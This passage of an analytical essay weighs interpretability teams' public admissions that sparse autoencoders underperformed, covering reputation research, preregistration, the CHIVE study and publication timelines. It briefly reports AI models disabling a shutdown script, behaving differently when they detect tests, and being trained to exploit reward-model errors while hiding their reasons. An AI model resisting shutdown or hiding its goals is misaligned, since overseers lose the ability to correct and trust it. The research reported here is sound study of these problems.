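The researchers also concede a point in the essay that counts against their whole field. They used to think that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that don't, and they no longer believe it. One reason was their investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which was supposed to solve maths problems in a computer terminal and to accept being shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script instead. The researchers didn't need interpretability tools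 to investigate this. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

Nanda told Wiblin that this was "slightly embarrassing" for the more elaborate techniques, which helps the case for simple methods. He added that he had thought the resistance might be real, while his manager had found the project boring, and that his manager had been right. This admission doesn't support any argument, so it gives some reason to think that Nanda admits mistakes even when he has little to gain.

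The Google DeepMind team's first piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's work. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did not beat this simple subtraction. In a footnote, the Google DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make such steering easier. Nobody outside the team could have held it to that expectation, so the admission was candid, although it also supports the case for simpler methods.

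The essay also raises the suspicion that the team wrote it because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. The team answers that it has a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact and sincerely thinks this approach is best. The denial may well be true, but it is almost worthless as evidence, because a team under pressure from its employer would be about as likely to issue it as a team that wasn't.

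More usefully, the team then points out that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same approach. Because they have no position at Google to protect, their agreement makes the approach more credible, though it doesn't explain why this team adopted it when it did.

The team could also benefit without any pressure from above. It acknowledges that working at Google gives it access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power, and that it considers these advantages when choosing projects. One of its examples is a search for strange behaviour in transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, which a university group couldn't have done. A commenter on the essay thought the approach was a particularly good fit for a large laboratory. The team argues that most of its advice applies elsewhere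 too, since simple methods need few resources. Still, a strategy that favours the newest models suits people who have access to them. Choosing a strategy for that reason is normal and no sign of bad faith, but it is one more reason not to treat the essay as a statement against interest.

The essay did draw some criticism. One long-standing sceptic of the field thanked Nanda for writing it and observed, "Most people pivot quietly," but also called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's habit of worshipping geniuses. Another commenter worried that the team's style of planning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The first was criticising the community's judgement and the second the team's new strategy, and neither faulted the team for admitting its failure.

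### How the employer changes the cost

Google makes its money from products such as Gemini, not from SAEs. If a method fails, Google's interpretability team can move to another one and keep its computers and salaries. The team therefore loses little by reporting a real failure or by giving up on a method too early. An admission of failure from such a team is weaker evidence than one from people whose jobs depended on the method.

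The CHIVE result was more awkward for Anthropic than the SAE report was for Google, because Anthropic uses similar tools for its system cards. AuditBench was less awkward, at least on SAEs, because the SAEs that scored poorly were Goodfire's. Publishing that score put Anthropic closer to the critic's position than to the committed proponent's.

In his exchange with Nanda, Marks volunteered a list of tasks on which SAEs had seemed to be the best method until someone found a good simple alternative. Two of his examples came from his own work. One was an "auditing game", in which researchers tried to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. An ordinary search of the training data by meaning turned out to be a strong competitor to SAEs. The other was his group's experiment on gender and professions. Marks leads interpretability research, so he had little to gain from listing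 results that make the whole field look less necessary.

An interpretability start-up such as Goodfire has more to lose than Google by reporting a failure. If it publishes a finding that its main method performs worse than a linear probe, its customers and investors will hear about it, and the company can't simply switch to other work. A frank report of failure from Goodfire would therefore be stronger evidence than one from Google. No comparable report from Goodfire has figured in this debate, but we can't tell from that alone whether Goodfire had no such failure, never ran such a comparison or did not publicise the result.

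University researchers have no customers, but they need publications, and a doctoral student may depend on a supervisor who is known for the method being tested. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues is the nearest academic example. Its first authors worked at MIT, but its two co-authors from Google DeepMind had the clearest stake in SAEs. It is hard to find an equally clear case of a purely academic group that promoted SAEs and then reported that the method had failed.

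The best-known admissions therefore come from large companies, which probably have the least to lose by making them. This would be expected if teams with less to lose are more likely to report their failures, but there are too few cases to establish that. Large companies also do much of the work on SAEs, so they would produce most of the admissions even if what a team had to lose made no difference.

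### What admitting an error costs other scientists

Nobody has measured how a negative result affects an interpretability researcher's career. Studies of other sciences, mainly psychology, suggest that scientists who admit a mistake lose less than they fear.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had failed to replicate a finding. Half imagined that the finding was their own and predicted how others would judge them. The rest imagined that it was another scientist's and judged that scientist. In each group, about half read that the original scientist had publicly admitted being wrong, and the others read that the scientist still believed in the effect. Participants then answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where a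 higher score meant a worse reputation.

Scientists evidently expect harsher treatment than their colleagues would give them. Those who imagined the finding was their own expected an average score of 2.87, where higher is harsher, but those judging someone else gave 2.24. These judges gave 2.09 to a scientist who conceded and 2.38 to one who did not, so conceding was the better choice.

The study has clear limits. The participants were mostly psychologists, and many came to it through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been especially active. They were also reacting to an imaginary case. Because the study had no group in which nothing had gone wrong, it shows only that scientists who concede are better regarded than those who refuse to, not that they are as well regarded as before.

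Ebersole, Axt and Nosek did include a neutral starting point in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016). They told 4,786 American adults that a researcher had found an interesting result and published it, and asked them to rate the researcher's ability, the researcher's ethics and the truth of the result. The adults then rated all three again for each of several things that might have happened next. The table gives the changes as Cohen's d, which is the change divided by the typical spread in the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

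| What happened next | Ability | Ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| The researcher's own repeat failed, and the researcher published it | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| The researcher's own repeat failed, and the researcher dismissed it | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
| The researcher moved on to other questions without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

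Publishing one's own failure raised perceived ability about as much as a successful replication by somebody else, and raised perceived ethics more. The worst choice was to move on without checking, which is close to the quiet pivot the commenter had in mind. Smaller groups of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers answered similarly, but the researchers were more forgiving of a colleague who moved on.

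However, being well regarded doesn't necessarily help a scientist get a job. In a separate question, the psychology researchers preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, yet they expected the second to have more success finding and keeping work. The survey also described failures without any detail that might have made people less generous. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites Ebersole and colleagues to support the view that researchers' fears may be well founded, because ratings of the original researcher fell when somebody else failed to repeat the result. The fall was slight to moderate, and larger when the researcher criticised the replication.

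Citations show how scientists respond to retractions in practice, and the response differs greatly between authors who confess and authors who are caught. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) examined 1,423 retractions, 312 of which the scientists had reported themselves. Their main analysis followed 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by authors with a single retraction. They compared each one with papers from the same field and year that had collected citations at the same rate before the retraction.

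The retracted papers lost more than 80 per cent of their yearly citations in the long run, whoever had reported the error. Citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 6.9 per cent on average, and by 12.5 per cent after five years or more, when somebody else had reported it. Lu and colleagues found no significant loss for the earlier papers when the authors had reported the error themselves.

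They suggest two reasons: readers may reward scientists for correcting themselves, or the errors that scientists report may be more innocent to begin with. The second reason fits Spence's condition well, because inviting scrutiny is much less risky for a scientist with one honest mistake than for one who has fabricated data in several papers. If readers understand this, they will take a voluntary correction as a sign that the rest of the work is sound. But the same pattern would appear if reporting had no effect and readers simply cared less about innocent errors, and the citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

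Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found a similar loss but did not separate out the scientists who had reported themselves. Citations to earlier work fell by 10 per cent on average after a retraction. They interpret this in Bayesian terms, with readers inferring that the earlier work was never very good. The working-paper version adds that eminent scientists suffered more than others after fraud or misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. That is mildly reassuring for a prominent team reporting an honest mistake.

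Google DeepMind retracted nothing, though. Its earlier papers on SAEs did not become false when a linear probe outperformed SAEs at one task. *Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, and notes that a failure to replicate has a much weaker effect, if any. A disappointing result for a method is less serious than either, so the team probably had less to fear than the scientists in any of these studies.

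*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, in which a group of psychologists publicly explained why they each no longer trusted a finding of their own. Coming forward is presumably easier alongside others, so a reader should infer a little less about each contributor's courage.

The same trade-off applies to interpretability. If admitting failure does a team little harm, more teams will do it, which is good for the field, but each admission is weaker evidence that the authors were reluctant to make it. How much weaker depends on what the authors expected when they decided to publish, not on what happened afterwards. Fetterman and Sassenberg's participants expected more damage than they would have suffered, so a team may feel it is taking a serious risk even when it isn't. That supports giving the March 2025 report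 some extra credit, because its authors could not be sure how people would receive it. By December they had seen the forum recommend their negative results to its readers. Teams that have reported failures since then could look at both examples and had much less reason to expect candour to hurt them.

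## Checking whether the test was fixed before the result

A researcher who sees the data before deciding what to test can nearly always find something that looks like a success. Preregistration makes this harder. Before collecting or analysing any data, the researcher posts a dated public record of the hypothesis, the test and the planned analysis, which readers can later compare with the paper. If the researcher tried twenty analyses and kept the best one, or rewrote the hypothesis to fit the data, the paper probably won't match the record.

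A registered report adds peer review at that early stage. The researcher submits the introduction and methods to a journal before doing the study. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researcher follows the plan. The researcher then has much less reason to avoid finding that the hypothesis failed.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They did in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and her colleagues think it plausible that registered reports contain fewer false positives or suffer less from selective publication. The comparison can't prove this, because researchers choose the format themselves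 and may prefer it for claims they already doubt.

A date stamp alone may lower the share of positive results much less than a registered report does. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. On average, 69 per cent of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68 per cent in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more often included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

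Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. At a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, for instance, reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run. Preregistration has not become normal practice, so it isn't suspicious when an interpretability team doesn't do it.

In most research, the freedom to choose a test after seeing the result produces false successes, because authors want their hypotheses to be right and their new methods to perform best. But a team that wants to move on from its method could use the same freedom to produce a false failure.

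### Four ways to make a good method fail

The simplest way to make a method fail is to choose a task that doesn't suit it. A commenter on the Google DeepMind report thought that Smith and colleagues had done this by accident. They argued that instead of a latent for harmful intent as the labels define it, an SAE might have one for the model's own, slightly different concept, which they called "schmarmful intent". A probe built on that latent would misclassify some prompts because the SAE had described the model correctly. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help to predict what a model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

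A team can also tune its method badly. The Google DeepMind team would have reported a gap about twice as large for single-latent probes if it had stopped at its first SAEs, before the extra training on chat data.

Or it can tune the baseline too well. Suppose that two methods are equally good, with a true score of 0.80, and that chance moves each measured score up or down by about 0.02. A team that tries one version of the SAE probe will measure 0.80 on average. If it tries ten versions of the baseline and reports only the best score, it will report about 0.83 on average. The baseline seems to win by 0.03, although it is no better. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the ten scores vary independently.)

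Small choices can decide which method wins, even without any such trick. Smith and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. The classifier in that work could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith's team tried this for detecting harmful intent and found that it helped only a little.

Finally, a team can stop testing as soon as the method loses. If an SAE and the method it is compared with are equally good, the SAE has an even chance of losing any one test. A team that keeps testing until the SAE loses, and then writes up only that test, has a seven in eight chance of getting its negative result within three tests.

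Preregistration deals well with selective stopping and with picking the best of ten scores, because the team states in advance how many tests it will run and how it will choose the settings. It doesn't help if the plan itself includes an unsuitable task or a badly trained SAE. The reviewers of a registered report might object to these before the experiment, when the team can still change the design.

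### How firmly a team can commit itself

Few machine-learning papers offer a public plan, so a reader usually has to make do with weaker commitments. The table lists the strongest first.

| Commitment | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public record | Changing the hypothesis, test or analysis unnoticed | An unfair comparison written into the plan |
| Blind test | Steering towards an answer the researchers already know | Choosing afterwards what to compare the result with |
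| Task chosen because the method should do well there | Choosing a task to make the method fail | Uneven tuning and selective stopping |
| Prediction recalled afterwards | Very little | Errors of memory, and a surprise that makes a better story |

The auditing game that Marks mentioned in his exchange with Nanda was a blind test. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The group made up 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. It taught the model about all 52, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide its reasons. Four other teams, who knew nothing about this, had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was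 the only one without access to the training data. The best team used SAEs and needed one researcher for 90 minutes.

The auditing teams didn't know the answer, so they couldn't have steered towards it, and their success is convincing. But the game's design didn't specify what to compare that success with. The researchers only later tried the search by meaning that rivalled SAEs, using the winning team's own prompt. They then thought of a harder case, in which the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching for the recipe found only more recipes, while the SAE latents active during the answer included some about the mistakes of reward models. The case for SAEs therefore weakened and then partly recovered after the blind part of the experiment was over.

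### A favourable task and a remembered prediction

The Google DeepMind team chose a task on which it expected SAEs to do well. That is a fairly good commitment, because a team looking for an excuse to drop SAEs would have had little reason to choose such a task. The team also wanted a task that it could measure objectively and that other people cared about. Readers have to take the team's word for these reasons.

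The prediction itself is weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues write that the result on unfamiliar data was "the opposite of what we predicted", but they don't link to a dated record of the prediction, and no public one seems to exist. Nanda (2024) promised to assess how well the method worked and what its biggest problems were in an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, but the talk's abstract makes no forecast.

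One useful public record shows that Nanda was asking the right question before his team published its answer. In 2024, he posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asking whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines on a downstream task within the next year. Forecasters put the chance at 63 per cent at one point. We can't tell from the question what his team expected from probes for harmful intent.

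The lack of a record of what the team expected matters little for the scores, which don't depend on anyone's expectations, but it matters more for the team's surprise. Readers tend to trust a result more when it surprised the people who produced it. Without a record, that surprise should add only a little trust here.

The team's attempts to improve the SAEs are more reassuring. The team retrained them on chat data, reset some of the latents so that they could learn new concepts, and even added the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data. None of these changes was enough to match the linear probe. Each attempt gave the SAEs another chance to succeed, which would have been a good reason to doubt a positive result but makes the negative one more credible.

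A written plan would also have helped with the argument between Marks and Nanda over what the result meant. If they had agreed in advance how to interpret a loss on unfamiliar data, neither could have changed the interpretation so easily afterwards.

### Dated forecasts from a critic

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a critic of the field, listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might achieve and gave each a probability. The paper appeared on 21 May. In *EIS XIII* (2024), posted the same day under the name scasper, he judged that it had achieved three of the ten, the same three he had rated above 50 per cent. It had not shown, for instance, that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

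Casper also scored the paper by taking the number of items it achieved and subtracting the sum of the probabilities he had given them. The score was −0.74, so he had expected about 3.74 achievements and seen 3. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* had a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no".

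Casper deserves more credit than most critics because his forecasts could have turned out wrong. But he forecast what a paper would contain, and a paper may leave out a test because nobody ran it rather than because the method failed.

Later that year, Casper published eight more forecasts, this time about the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. A member of the Google DeepMind team made a related objection, that the contents of the "next paper" depend on how a team divides up its work, and suggested forecasting what will happen by a given date instead. The same comment mentioned a paper reporting negative results as something the team might publish. This is some evidence that the team was open to publishing a failure, though the comment didn't commit anyone to doing so.

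### How CHIVE tests an explanation

The CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) study comes close to the kind of test that the commenter on the Google DeepMind report asked for, because it is about predicting what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues reason that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict how that behaviour will change when the prompt changes.

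They began with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. The main experiments used Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open Google model. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30 per cent of the time.

In one case, Gemma was explaining a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

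An investigating agent tried to find the cause by editing the prompt and drawing 30 new responses after each edit. It made between 5 and 15 edits per investigation, and usually at least 10 for the data used to test the tools. The error remained when the agent removed the surrounding code, but fell to 1 response in 30 when it renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", so Gemma's answer had apparently depended on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

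In each investigation, before the agent made any edits, the pipeline fixed a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response showed the behaviour, and a separate model applied that question to every response. The agent therefore couldn't redefine the error after seeing which edits worked. Another model described each edit without knowing its effect.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was no more than 15, and left out claims where it fell in between. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

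They then removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects they could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. They also balanced the true and false claims, and together these steps reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

For each claim, a predicting agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, the agent saw only the claim and the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also call one tool up to five times.

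| Tool | What the agent chose | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A stretch of the transcript and a question | An answer about the activations there |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Up to 32 positions in the text | A description in prose of the activation at each |
| SAE | Up to 32 positions in the text | The 15 most active latents at each, with their labels |

The agent could read activations but not change them or edit the prompt. Otherwise it could have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

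The team chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, since most of those games posed a different task. In them, researchers had trained a secret into a model, and the secret tended to show up as a concept that appeared nowhere in the conversation. If a model had been trained to hide a particular word, for example, an auditor could look for an active concept that nobody had mentioned. In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the prompt. Even in the earlier games, SAEs had a mixed record, since they had given AuditBench's agent little benefit.

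### What the tools added

None of the tools improved the predictions. The table gives the results for Gemma as AUROC, which here is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one.

| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
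| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

For GPT-5.5 and Opus, the differences were too small to matter. Gemini did clearly worse with the natural-language autoencoder and the SAE. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering.

The team tried hard to get better results from the tools, varying the number of calls and the number of positions per call. Across these settings, the change in AUROC for Opus ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. The 0.012 loss was for the natural-language autoencoder at its standard settings, but the scores in the table imply a loss of only 0.006 there. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but neither figure shows an improvement.

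The team also rewrote the prompts by hand and had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. On short transcripts, the team gave the agent the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of every position at once, in case the agent had been choosing positions badly. None of these changes helped. Trying many settings made the tools more likely to look good by chance, which is the opposite of the bias from tuning the baseline too well.

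The tools' output did influence the agent. In their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the parameter names were causing the problem. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a video channel, "xqc", that it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's output mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

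Overall, the tools made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the agent's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. A model that checked the natural-language autoencoder's outputs found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common, but the agent could mostly get the same information from the transcript.

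### Could CHIVE have detected a useful gain?

The paper doesn't mention any preregistration, so readers can't tell how many designs the team considered. Removing the filters and using all 4,433 claims gave the same result, so the team did not get its negative result by discarding inconvenient claims. The baseline of 0.81 also left plenty of room for improvement, so there was no ceiling like the one in Google DeepMind's probing test.

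There is also direct evidence that predictions could be better than those Opus made from the transcript alone. The team trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, the trained Qwen3-8B beat Opus by 0.015 and a much larger Qwen model beat Opus by 0.033. This advantage doesn't seem to come from a model predicting its own behaviour, because in a separate experiment a different model trained on the same examples did just as well.

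It is unclear how small a gain the study could have detected, because Karvonen and colleagues don't report the limits of the confidence intervals for the tools. They do report them for a similar comparison, between the trained Qwen3-8B and Opus on 1,497 filtered claims, where the interval ran from −0.021 to +0.020. The tools were tested on nearly as many claims, so a margin of about 0.02 either way is a reasonable guess. The margin could well be smaller, because the same agent made both sets of predictions and would have made many of the same errors in each.

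A margin of error of 0.02 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.01. By the usual rule, a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, so this one had that chance of detecting a gain of nearly 0.03. It would usually have missed a gain of 0.01. On the unfiltered claims, the margin for a similar comparison was about 0.0125, so the study had the same four-in-five chance of detecting a gain of a little under 0.02.

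For comparison, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.026 when both read only the transcript. So CHIVE could probably have detected a tool that helped as much as switching to a somewhat better predictor. A tool that helped less would hardly be worth the extra calls for this purpose.

The more serious doubt is whether the task suited the tools. CHIVE includes only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt, and much of it is simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Researchers most need these tools when they can't run such an experiment, for instance to find out whether a model misbehaved because it secretly suspected it was being tested. A model might represent this suspicion more clearly than its reasons for a coding mistake. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but they think the tools' failure on easier, checkable cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. The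 study also tested only tools that read activations, so methods that examine a model's weights or intervene in its computations might do better.

The team looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. It described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, both models named the cause within their first three guesses at least six times out of ten. This weakens the possible defence that the tools are mainly for suggesting explanations, not choosing between them. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

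The team has released its claims and the code for its filters. Anyone who thinks a better tool would succeed can publish the gain they expect and the settings they will use before testing that tool on the same claims.

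## Measuring the delay between the claim and the correction

Google DeepMind's negative report came out 17 months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Different companies published the two documents, and some of those 17 months passed before DeepMind had its result, so the gap shouldn't be read as time that interpretability researchers spent keeping quiet about a problem.

Four dates matter when a team corrects itself: when it made the claim, when it first saw a sign of failure, when it decided to drop the method, and when it published the correction. Outsiders usually see only the first and last. Suppose a team promotes a method in January, gets its first bad result in September, drops the method in November and publishes the correction in December. Outsiders see a delay of eleven months, although the team held the bad result for only three.

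The visible interval is therefore the longest a team could have withheld a result, provided that the failure came after the claim. A team that had already seen its method fail when it promoted the method withheld the result for longer.

### The public dates

Nanda's page on the forum where the team posts its work gives exact dates for most of the Google DeepMind entries from July 2024 to March 2025.

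| Date | Event | Who |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Anthropic |
| 19 April 2024 | First progress update, with some negative results | Google DeepMind |
| 21 May 2024 | Millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 19 July 2024 | Early access to SAEs for Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind |
| 1 November 2024 | Encouraging first results for SAE probes | Kantamneni, Engels and their mentors |
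| February 2025 | Full probing study, now negative | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| 26 March 2025 | Negative report on harmful intent | Google DeepMind |
| December 2025 | Strategy essay admitting "tactical errors" | Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | AuditBench | Anthropic and partners |
| 21 August 2026 | CHIVE | Anthropic and its Fellows Program |

The delay can be anything from 4 to 34 months, depending on which claim and which correction a reader pairs.

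| From | To | Interval | Same team or company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Google DeepMind's negative report | 17 months | No |
| Latents from Claude 3 Sonnet | Google DeepMind's negative report | 10 months | No |
| Google DeepMind's first update | Its negative report | 11 months | Yes |
| Early access to the Gemma 2 SAEs | Google DeepMind's negative report | 8 months | Yes |
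| Google DeepMind's first update | Its strategy essay | 19 months | Yes |
| Encouraging probing results | The same authors' post reversing them, 3 March 2025 | 4 months | Yes |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | AuditBench | 28 months | Yes |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | CHIVE | 34 months | Yes |

The intervals of 8 and 11 months are the most relevant for judging Google DeepMind's candour, because they run from the team's own promotion of SAEs to its own negative results. The 17-month interval better reflects how quickly the field as a whole tested an idea. Anthropic looks much slower by this measure, but neither AuditBench nor CHIVE was meant to correct its first SAE paper, and Anthropic had discussed problems with the method long before. Its Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes interpretability research, lists an update for July 2024 on "five hurdles" and on "dark matter", a name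 for the features that SAEs fail to find.

CHIVE's other two tools, the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, are newer than SAEs. CHIVE does not overturn their earlier successes in auditing games, so counting the months from their introduction would wrongly suggest that a correction had taken place.

Readers of Anthropic's system cards have more reason to care about the delay between relying on a tool and checking it than about the delay between a claim and its correction. Anthropic had begun to rely on such tools before CHIVE, and Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the case studies in the system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

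### What the team had reported by April 2024

On 19 April 2024 Nanda posted *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of small findings that Google DeepMind's team did not consider ready for a paper. Several were failures. Anthropic had proposed a training trick called "ghost grads" to revive latents that never activate, but the team found that it did worse than the usual remedy of resetting them. The trick became competitive once the team weakened it as the share of dead latents fell. The team also tried some of Anthropic's other suggestions for training SAEs and adopted only one. It had hoped to study SAEs on toy models, where experiments are quick, but neither of the two kinds it tried worked out.

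All of this concerned how to train SAEs. The team's steering experiments came closer to testing whether SAEs were worth training. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some topic or mood. The team tried to use SAEs to improve on two published vectors, one for anger and one for weddings. A single SAE latent for anger worked better than the published vector. For weddings, a vector built only from latents that the researchers could understand was much worse than the original.

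In hindsight, the wedding result resembles the March 2025 result, in which probes using a few readable latents also lost information that the full activations contained. But with one success and one failure, the team had little reason in April 2024 to conclude that SAEs didn't work.

The date also helps in checking the team's later account of itself. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recalls learning little, in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. Those six months end in April 2024. The recollection suits the team's later argument for a new strategy, but it agrees with the update written at the time, in which the team said it was uncertain how useful SAE research would be for safety.

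If the recollection is right, the team had no answer to withhold for the first 6 of the 17 months, so those months are not evidence of a lack of candour. The team was slow to ask the question, which is a fault of research judgement, and the essay admits this.

### Narrowing down the hidden dates

The team has not said when it first saw SAE probes lose or when it decided to put SAE research aside, but the result on harmful intent cannot be older than the SAEs that produced it. Outsiders got early access to SAEs for Gemma 2 in July 2024, and the team presumably had them somewhat sooner, so it could have held the result for at most eight months or a little more. The real figure is probably much lower, since the team also had to assemble its dataset, train the probes, and retrain the SAEs on chat data after disappointing first scores.

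Some time passed between the experiments and the report. In the exchange that Marks copied to the forum, Conmy, a co-author, said he had done little mechanistic interpretability since working on the initial experiments. The write-up seems to have been quick. Smith and colleagues discuss the February 2025 probing study throughout, and the published text still contained two "TODO" notes where cross-references should have been, which a team that had spent months revising the report would probably have removed.

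Nanda's forum page gives a rough clue to when the decision was made. It lists 15 posts from 18 July to the end of 2024, 13 of them with SAEs in the title. From January 2025 until the negative report it lists four, and the only one about SAEs is the post that reversed the encouraging probing results. This drop would fit a decision around the turn of the year, but it is weak evidence because it would also fit the calendar of the training programme in which Nanda mentors researchers.

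On 24 February 2025, a month before Google DeepMind reported the bad news about SAEs, its safety team advertised jobs in a new "Applied Interpretability" subteam. The subteam would use models' internals directly to make products safer, so the organisation was already investing in more practical work when the report came out.

### What a delay can mean

A fair test takes time, and promising results can fade before it is finished. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished once they built a strong baseline. In one experiment, they let the SAE probes use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in a text, and the share of cases in which these probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the baseline still used only the last token, the final word or piece of a word. When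 they let it use the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent. Publishing after the first step would have been faster but would have given readers the wrong impression.

A team may also lack a suitable task. In April 2024 the Google DeepMind team doubted that it could find safety-relevant concepts in the small models it was studying. To test SAEs on harmful requests, it needed SAEs for a capable chat model, and the Gemma 2 SAEs it eventually used did not come out until July. This explains why the harmful-intent test came late, but not why the team ran so few other practical tests, since it had tested steering on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

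Reluctance to accept a bad result is harder to rule out. Kantamneni and Engels say that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and Smith's team had at least as much invested in the method. Outsiders can't easily tell reluctance from thoroughness after a bad result, because both lead a team to run more experiments. After a good result, though, a reluctant team stops checking. Kantamneni and Engels kept looking for stronger baselines when their SAE probes were ahead, and their positive result became a negative one. Smith's team had no early win in the harmful-intent experiment that would allow the same test, so its extra work on the SAEs could have come from thoroughness or reluctance.

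Finally, a team may hold back bad news until it has something better to announce. The job advertisement of February 2025 makes this conceivable. But the March report named only a few directions the team meant to explore, and the team did not present a full alternative until December. A team waiting for a replacement would have had good reason to delay the report longer.

These readings are compatible with one another. The dates fit slow testing better than long concealment, but only a private record, such as dated experiment logs, could show how many weeks the team spent deciding whether to publish.

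### Whether outsiders got there first

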